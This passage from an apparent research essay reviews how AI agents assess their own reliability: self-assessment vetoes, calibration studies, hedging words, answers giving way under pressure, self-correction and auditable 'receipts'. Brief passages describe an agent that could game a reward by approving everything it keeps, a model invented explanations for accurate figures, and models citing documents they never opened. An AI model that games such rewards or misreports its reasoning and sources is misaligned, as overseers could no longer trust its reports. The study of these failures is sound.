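Agolli replies that an AI agent might have this sensitivity even though its self-assessment can't use it. Suppose an internal signal is present in 95 per cent of the well-founded cases and 5 per cent of the ill-founded ones, and the agent keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present. It keeps 95 well-founded conclusions and 45 ill-founded ones, and scores 50. The self-assessment relies on a different check:

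| Internal signal | Self-assessment | Well-founded | Ill-founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Justified | 38 | 1 |
| Present | Unjustified | 57 | 44 |
| Absent | Justified | 2 | 19 |
| Absent | Unjustified | 3 | 836 |

A self-assessment can be reliable overall and still be wrong in most of the cases where it would overrule the agent. Here it is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. But a veto matters only in the second row, where the agent would otherwise keep the conclusion, and there the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of 101 cases. Adding a veto therefore lowers the score from 50 to 37.

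The result depends heavily on the scoring. If keeping an ill-founded conclusion lowered the score by more than about 1.3 times as much as keeping a well-founded one raised it, the veto would improve the score. Many mistakes do much more harm than that. Agolli also acknowledges that nobody has shown that any current system has such a signal. The closest evidence comes from a study in which a program that read a model's internal states detected its wrong answers better than the model did when asked. The program scored 0.85 and the model 0.74, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But a wrong answer isn't the same as bad reasoning, which sometimes leads to a right answer.

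The example supports checking more strongly than it supports ignoring self-assessment. Suppose a check deducts 0.2 points and always shows whether the reasoning was sound. It is worth running on the 101 disputed conclusions before the agent reports them, because 44 are ill-founded, but not on the 39 that pass self-assessment, because only one is. If the designer has measured how often disputed conclusions are right, the agent can record a credence of 56 per cent and check before doing anything expensive.

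Agolli also warns designers not to reward an agent merely for agreeing with its self-assessment. The agent could earn the reward by approving everything it keeps, and would then lose the information about which conclusions to check.

### How well stated confidence matches accuracy

A model's self-assessment is usually a percentage, and poor calibration can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose an agent is 95 per cent sure that the port will be open, but is right only 85 per cent of the time when it is that sure. It will keep the booking because it puts the chance of a closure at 5 per cent, when the real chance is 15 per cent, high enough to justify the detour.

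ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and recorded their confidence in each answer. Some were practically unanswerable, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. They used the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent.

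The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the two best scores, but it was underconfident on all four types of question.

A model can be well calibrated on one task and badly calibrated on another. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that most models tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points, but that GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence in July was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50 per cent chance of solving, and then to try to solve them. Excluding unclear and already solved problems left 87. The model's average forecast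 was 62 per cent, but it solved only nine problems, or about 10 per cent.

| Stated chance of success | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 38% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 0% |

The model chose the problems itself, which probably made its overconfidence look worse, because anyone who picks the tasks that seem easiest will tend to pick those whose difficulty they have underestimated. The model's forecasts were still useful for choosing between problems. Given a random pair of one solved and one unsolved problem, there is a 71 per cent chance that the model gave the solved one the higher forecast.

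*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a small case study of six frontier models, found that for five of them stated confidence gave no useful indication of which answers were right. Average confidence differed reliably between models, so a high figure mostly indicated which model had given it. Average confidence can't be used to rank models by accuracy either. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models a chart-reading quiz. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both had an average confidence of about 98 per cent, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97 per cent of the time and Gemini 84 per cent.

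A designer should therefore measure the agent's calibration on its own tasks and replace its stated probabilities with ones based on its results. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra solved three of the eight problems it gave itself an 80 to 89 per cent chance of solving. The formula for estimating a source's reliability from its track record gives 4/10, so the designer could treat the model's next forecast in that range as 40 per cent. Eight cases are too few for a precise estimate, but they support 40 per cent much better than 80.

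### Whether hedges match internal confidence

Models often express confidence with hedges such as "probably" rather than percentages. A model might use these words differently from people and still use them consistently. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models for this consistency on 11 sets of questions. To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged this confidence over all sentences containing a given hedge.

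Within one set of questions, the average confidence for a hedge predicted the model's confidence in new sentences to within 8 to 16 percentage points. On a different set, the error rose to between 12 and 29 points. Most hedges had similar confidence levels, so "probably" and "possibly" might indicate nearly the same confidence.

Most models ranked their hedges in a fairly consistent order across tasks, but this was largely because they were more confident when they used no hedge. For Qwen3-32B, the average correlation between rankings was 0.88 when unhedged sentences were included and 0.27 when they weren't. An agent reading another model's report can therefore learn something from whether a sentence has a hedge, but should be careful about treating "likely" as stronger than "possibly".

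### Consistent answers that give way

Liu and Cohan's measure counts a model as confident if it keeps giving the same answer, but such answers can be easy to overturn. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found 995 questions that Qwen3-30B answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, its accuracy on these questions fell to 33.8 per cent. In one example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until several other agents agreed on Jacob Palis.

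The model had started with the right answer every time, so the test counted any change of mind as a mistake, and an agent that never listened to anyone would have scored 100 per cent. The fall is still a reason not to use repeated answers as the only measure of confidence, because asking the model again doesn't show how it will respond to a confident post that disagrees with it.

Xu and colleagues had more success predicting which answers a model would stick to by asking it about related facts. In milder tests on four models, they compared the 35 per cent of answers whose related facts the model knew best with the 35 per cent whose related facts it knew worst. When other agents put pressure on Qwen3, its accuracy fell by 18 per cent in the first group and 29 per cent in the second. Before relying on its memory of a port's opening hours, an agent could similarly ask itself who runs the port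 and which terminals it has. If it gets those facts wrong, it should look up the hours.

Asking the models to reconsider their answers in a second turn usually reduced the damage. For the second group of Qwen3's answers, the fall shrank from 29 to 16 per cent. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped less reliably and sometimes made the damage worse.

### Self-correction without outside feedback

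Reconsidering works best when a model can check its own answer. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers without new information. One task was to find values that make a logical formula true, which can be very hard, although checking a proposed solution is easy. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 35 to 65 per cent and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 76 to 94. The models changed a correct answer to a wrong one in at most 2.1 per cent of cases.

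On harder reasoning and knowledge questions, the models changed up to 13.25 per cent of their answers from right to wrong. Haiku reached that rate on one set of multiple-choice questions, where it changed 12.75 per cent from wrong to right and so ended up slightly less accurate than before. In a word game with no single right answer, Haiku replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns, and its score fell.

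All five models in Stav's study improved on the logic task, so Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) go too far in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* when they say that agents generally can't correct their own errors without external feedback. But a second look can't supply missing evidence. If the port agent rereads the post, it may notice that it misread the date or made an arithmetic mistake, but it won't learn whether the driver had seen an official notice. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found that models improved both with and without outside resources, but more steadily with them.

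### Letting others find the mistake

Someone else can correct an agent more easily if they can see what its conclusion depends on. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, propose that agents should be *falsifiable*, meaning that others can test their conclusions and show them to be wrong. On request, an agent should list its evidence, the tools it used and how it vetted its sources. It should also give the weight it assigned to conflicting evidence and the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. For the port, the record might look like this:

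- **Decision:** Reroute, because the chance of a closure is 24 per cent and the threshold is 10 per cent.
- **Grounds:** A prior of 5 per cent from the season and the weather forecast, and one forum post with a likelihood ratio of 5.9.
- **Main doubt:** A 30 per cent chance, before reading the post, that the forum was uninformative.
- **What would reverse it:** Confirmation from the port authority that the port will open, or an independent post on the same forum saying "open", which would lower the chance of a closure to about 7.5 per cent.

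A dispatcher who reads this may know that the forum is about a different port with a similar name, which the agent would never have discovered by reviewing its own reasoning. She also learns from the last entry what to look for. Each condition has to be something she could find out before the lorry leaves. "The port turns out to be open" would be correct but useless, because nobody will know until tomorrow.

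Marchal and colleagues note that a model's explanation may be a plausible story for an answer it had already reached. Sánchez describes a case in which Anthropic's Fable 5 combined accurate figures with invented explanations, and recommends giving every claim a "receipt" that links it to its evidence. A reader can check a receipt without trusting the model's account of itself, because the receipt doesn't explain why the model reached its answer.

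Such links are most useful when the evidence is hard to find. Sánchez gave agents from six companies questions about invented financial documents, first with only the relevant files and then with many irrelevant ones added. Their accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points. (Sánchez warns that some of the study's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded.)

A receipt can still point to a weak source, such as the driver's post. The agent's software should also save the links as the agent works, because a model that writes them afterwards may cite a document it never opened.
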